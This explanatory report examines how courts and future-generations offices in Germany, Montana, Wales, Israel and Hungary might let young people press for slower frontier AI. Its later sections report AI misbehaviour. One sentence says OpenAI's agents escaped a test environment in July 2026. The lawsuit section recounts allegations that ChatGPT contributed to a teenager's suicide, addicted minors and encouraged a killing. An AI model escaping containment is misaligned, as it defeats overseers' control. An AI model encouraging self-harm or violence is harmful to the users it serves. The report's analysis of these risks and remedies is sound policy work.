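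Suppose a country has a carbon budget of 100 units. If it emits nine units a year for ten years, it has ten left, and its people must give up fossil fuels almost at once. If it emits six a year, it has 40 left, enough for nearly seven more years at that rate. In the first case, a 15-year-old would face the sudden stop at 25, by which time more than half of today's 80-year-olds would be dead.

Nearly everything people do causes emissions, so the judges reasoned that stopping them suddenly would restrict almost every kind of freedom. The constitution would require these restrictions as the emissions budget ran out, so the Act was already limiting the freedom people would have after 2030. The complainants could sue at once because a lawsuit might be useless by the time the restrictions arrived. The court ruled that one generation must not use up much of the budget while making only a small share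 of the cuts.

This right to future freedom belonged to people already alive. The court recognised a separate duty towards future generations, but refused to hear two environmental associations that tried to sue as "advocates of nature". Complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not claim the right either, because restrictions in Germany would not apply to them.

Parliament had until the end of 2022 to explain how emissions would fall after 2030. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the plans had to come early enough, and in enough detail, for people to prepare. Within two months, Parliament raised the cut required by 2030 to 65%, added a cut of 88% by 2040 and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court had not ordered a tougher 2030 target.

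The targets the young complainants won still stand, but a later majority weakened their enforcement. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's Climate Action Law* explains that the government once had to introduce an immediate programme whenever a sector such as transport exceeded its yearly limit. Since a reform in 2024, it has to act only if projections show total emissions exceeding the budget for two years in a row.

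### Why AI has no equivalent budget

Even the carbon budget was uncertain. Complainants from abroad argued that Germany could emit 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, while the government's environmental advisers put the figure at 6.7 billion. The court took the advisers' estimate into account but would not treat it as an exact legal limit. Estimates of catastrophe risk from AI differ far more, from well under 1% to over 90%. A government could declare that the total risk must stay below 1%, but nobody could work out how much a new model had added to it.

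Slowing AI could also delay treatments that would save lives, and the people waiting for them have the same constitutional right to life as the young. In 2005 the German court heard the case of a teenager with a muscle-wasting disease. It ruled that public health insurance could not refuse to pay for an unproven treatment if a patient had a life-threatening illness, no standard treatment existed and there was some prospect of benefit. The ruling concerned access to an existing treatment and creates no right to faster research, but judges asked to slow AI would probably have to consider the claims of sick people of all ages.

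The court's concern about a sudden stop applies better to AI. If governments don't prepare and the danger becomes obvious later, they may have to restrict computing abruptly and severely. A young complainant could ask a court to make the government prepare ways to slow AI. The AI companies' employees asked for similar preparations in their letter in the summer of 2026. An 80-year-old would have little reason to object, because preparing for a slowdown doesn't delay any medical treatment.

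### The German case about the end of the world

An earlier German case more closely resembled the argument about AI. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, which runs the collider, and she wanted the German government to press for lower-energy experiments.

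The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected her complaint but held that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. When a scientific project could cause an apocalyptic disaster, current knowledge must rule that disaster out for practical purposes. If experts are seriously discussing a plausible way for it to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions and, if it is helping to create the danger, stop doing so.

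*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the woman lost because she could not coherently explain how the atom-smasher would destroy the Earth. Most physicists considered such a disaster impossible, and the minority who disagreed claimed only that nobody had disproved their theories. Physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth.

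A complaint about AI would have much better evidence than the collider complaint did. Some leading researchers and heads of AI companies consider a catastrophe possible, and superintelligence has no natural equivalent that has proved safe over billions of years. Under the standard from the collider case, the German state might have a duty to take precautions.

The complaint could still easily fail. The judges left the government to assess scientific disputes, and a complainant has to show that the state's protection is missing or completely inadequate. Germany could point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most of these developers are American, so Germany has less influence over them than it had over CERN as a member state. The collider decision also came from a panel of three judges, so it carries less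 weight than the climate order.

The collider standard protects the lives of an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old equally. The argument from future freedom gives the young a stronger claim because they are more likely to live to see the restrictions.

### Held v. Montana

In Montana, 16 young people sued the state in 2020 over a law that prevented its agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed fossil fuel projects. The plaintiffs were aged 5 to 22 when the case came to trial in June 2023. They relied on the state constitution's promise of "a clean and healthful environment in Montana for present and future generations" (quoted in Fenwick, *Montana Supreme Court Sides with Youth Climate Activists*, 2024).

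The plaintiffs' lawyers called 21 witnesses and the state called three. A fourth witness for the state, the climate scientist Judith Curry, withdrew at the last minute, according to The New Republic's *How Kids Pulled Off a Climate Sneak Attack in Montana*. The plaintiffs described harm they were already suffering, such as breathing wildfire smoke. In August 2023 Judge Kathy Seeley ruled for them and rejected the state's argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter. TRT World's *Landmark ruling* quotes her finding that "every additional ton" of greenhouse gases worsened their injuries.

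Montana's Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2024 by six votes to one. It held that the right to a healthy environment includes a "stable climate system", and that the plaintiffs had enough of a personal stake to sue, as Eggert reports in *Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit*. The ruling struck down the ban on considering emissions but didn't limit how much Montana could emit.

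Republican lawmakers responded in 2025 with three new laws on environmental reviews and air pollution. Thirteen of the original plaintiffs asked the Montana Supreme Court to strike them down. The court refused that December because the plaintiffs had not shown an emergency that justified bypassing the lower courts. Eggert (2026), in *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs' Bid to Block Laws*, reports that the chief justice noted they had waited seven months after the laws took effect, and that it could be years before the laws' validity is settled. The plaintiffs filed a new case in a district court in January 2026 with three new plaintiffs, according to Our Children's Trust's *Montana Youth Enforce Supreme Court Climate Victory*.

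Young people have had less success in American federal courts. Judges dismissed *Juliana v. United States*, an earlier youth climate lawsuit, and in June 2026 an appeals court rejected a similar case that 22 plaintiffs aged 7 to 25 had brought against three of President Trump's energy orders. The judges called the harm the plaintiffs expected from the orders speculative and said courts lacked the power to grant what the plaintiffs wanted, according to KBZK's *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*.

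An AI lawsuit modelled on *Held* would face three serious problems. First, no American state constitution contains a right to safety from AI equivalent to Montana's environmental protections. Second, the *Held* plaintiffs could show that smoke and drought had already harmed them, but nobody can show an existing injury from a future extinction. Third, AI experts would disagree in court about whether one more training run adds any danger, whereas climate scientists can estimate how much warming an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes.

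But Montana has also made it harder for the state to restrict computing. Under its Right to Compute Act of 2025, the state must have a compelling reason for any restriction on the lawful use of computers that affects people's basic rights, and must keep the restriction narrow. Preventing extinction would surely be a compelling reason, but the state would have to show that the danger was real.

Court cases are slow, too. *Held* took nearly five years from the first filing to the Montana Supreme Court's ruling, longer than ChatGPT had existed by December 2026. Judges can halt a project while they consider a case, but plaintiffs usually need strong evidence of imminent harm.

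### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has an official who represents future generations and can act without a lawsuit. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards, to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. They must work towards seven goals, including prosperity, health, equality and global responsibility. They must also think about the long term, prevent problems, work with one another, consider how their goals interact and involve the people affected.

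The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who serves for seven years, advises public bodies and can formally review how they make decisions. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow any recommendations from a review, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same aim, and it must publish its response. The commissioner cannot fine a public body or overturn its decisions.

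Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Howe may have influenced him, but he cited the cost and the environmental damage, which were good reasons even without her opposition. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure. The judge held that the Act set broad aims that individuals could not enforce in court.

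Official reviews have found that the Act changed the way many public bodies plan, but less than its supporters had hoped. The Auditor General for Wales, who checks how public bodies spend their money, found in 2020 that they were applying the Act's principles but needed to do so more consistently. In 2021, a committee of the Welsh parliament identified short-term funding as an obstacle. In 2025, the Auditor General concluded that the Act was still not changing the whole public sector as lawmakers had intended.

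The commissioner would have little control over frontier AI, because the Act covers Welsh public bodies and the leading developers are private companies outside Wales. The commissioner could still press a Welsh council to consider the long-term effects of a data centre before granting permission. But the Act doesn't settle whether faster AI would be good for future generations. Its goal of a healthier Wales could justify AI that speeds up medical research, while its goal of global responsibility could justify delay until AI is safer.

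The Welsh Act also covers people not yet born, unlike the freedom argument in Germany. If a commissioner gave their interests great weight, the disagreement between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would affect the result much less.

### The offices that Israel and Hungary gave up

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could examine proposed laws, demand information from government departments and ask for time to prepare an opinion. He had no veto, but asking for time could delay a bill that the government wanted to pass quickly. When his term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and parliament later abolished the post. Some members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its power to interfere in their work.

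Hungary created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, and Sándor Fülöp became commissioner in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment and challenge official decisions. In 2012, a single human rights commissioner took over the work of Hungary's separate ombudsmen under a new constitution. A deputy now represents future generations, with a smaller staff and less power to act independently.

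These examples suggest that offices able to obstruct a government are the hardest to keep. The Welsh commissioner, who can only make recommendations, has lasted longer than either the Israeli commission or the independent Hungarian office. Three cases are too few to prove that power was the reason, and Hungary was also reorganising its whole constitution at the time. The German court is much better protected because its powers come from the constitution, which parliament can change only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

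An AI commissioner would need stronger powers than Shoham had. Holding up a bill could delay a harmful law, but it would not slow AI development, which can continue without any new law. To protect the young from a catastrophe, the commissioner would need the power to delay the training or release of a model. AI companies would then have strong reasons to campaign to abolish the office, and one industry-backed group alone raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms.

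The office would also need a rule for weighing the lives of people who might die during a delay. If its legal duty were only to the young, it could ignore an 80-year-old's interests. Parliament could instead ask it to publish estimates of how each delay would affect people of different ages and leave the decision to elected politicians, although the estimates would be very uncertain.

### Legal action for young people over AI

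No court appears to have ruled on whether the pace of frontier AI development violates young people's rights, and no prominent lawsuit seeks a slowdown on the grounds that young people have more years of life at stake. The lawsuits brought on their behalf concern harm that chatbots have allegedly already caused.

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar case that the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin brought that November. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. A San Francisco court combined several such cases into one proceeding in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which says OpenAI released products without enough testing.

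The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has made minors addicted and that the company neglected safety to win "the AI arms race".

OpenAI introduced parental controls within about a month of the Raine lawsuit. The lawsuit probably helped bring about this practical gain for families, but it didn't slow the development of more powerful models. The lawsuits also concern harm to older people. One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his 83-year-old mother.

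These cases could still affect the pace of AI. If courts make companies pay for harm caused by poor testing, they will have a reason to test for longer before releasing a model. Such liability would do less to prevent a catastrophe that begins inside a company. OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment when they escaped in July 2026, and liability for products sold to the public might not cover such an accident.

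Young people have had some influence on laws about catastrophic risk through Encode, a youth organisation that campaigned for new rules in California and New York. They have had less influence through official bodies. United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is not legally binding and does not limit how fast companies may develop AI.
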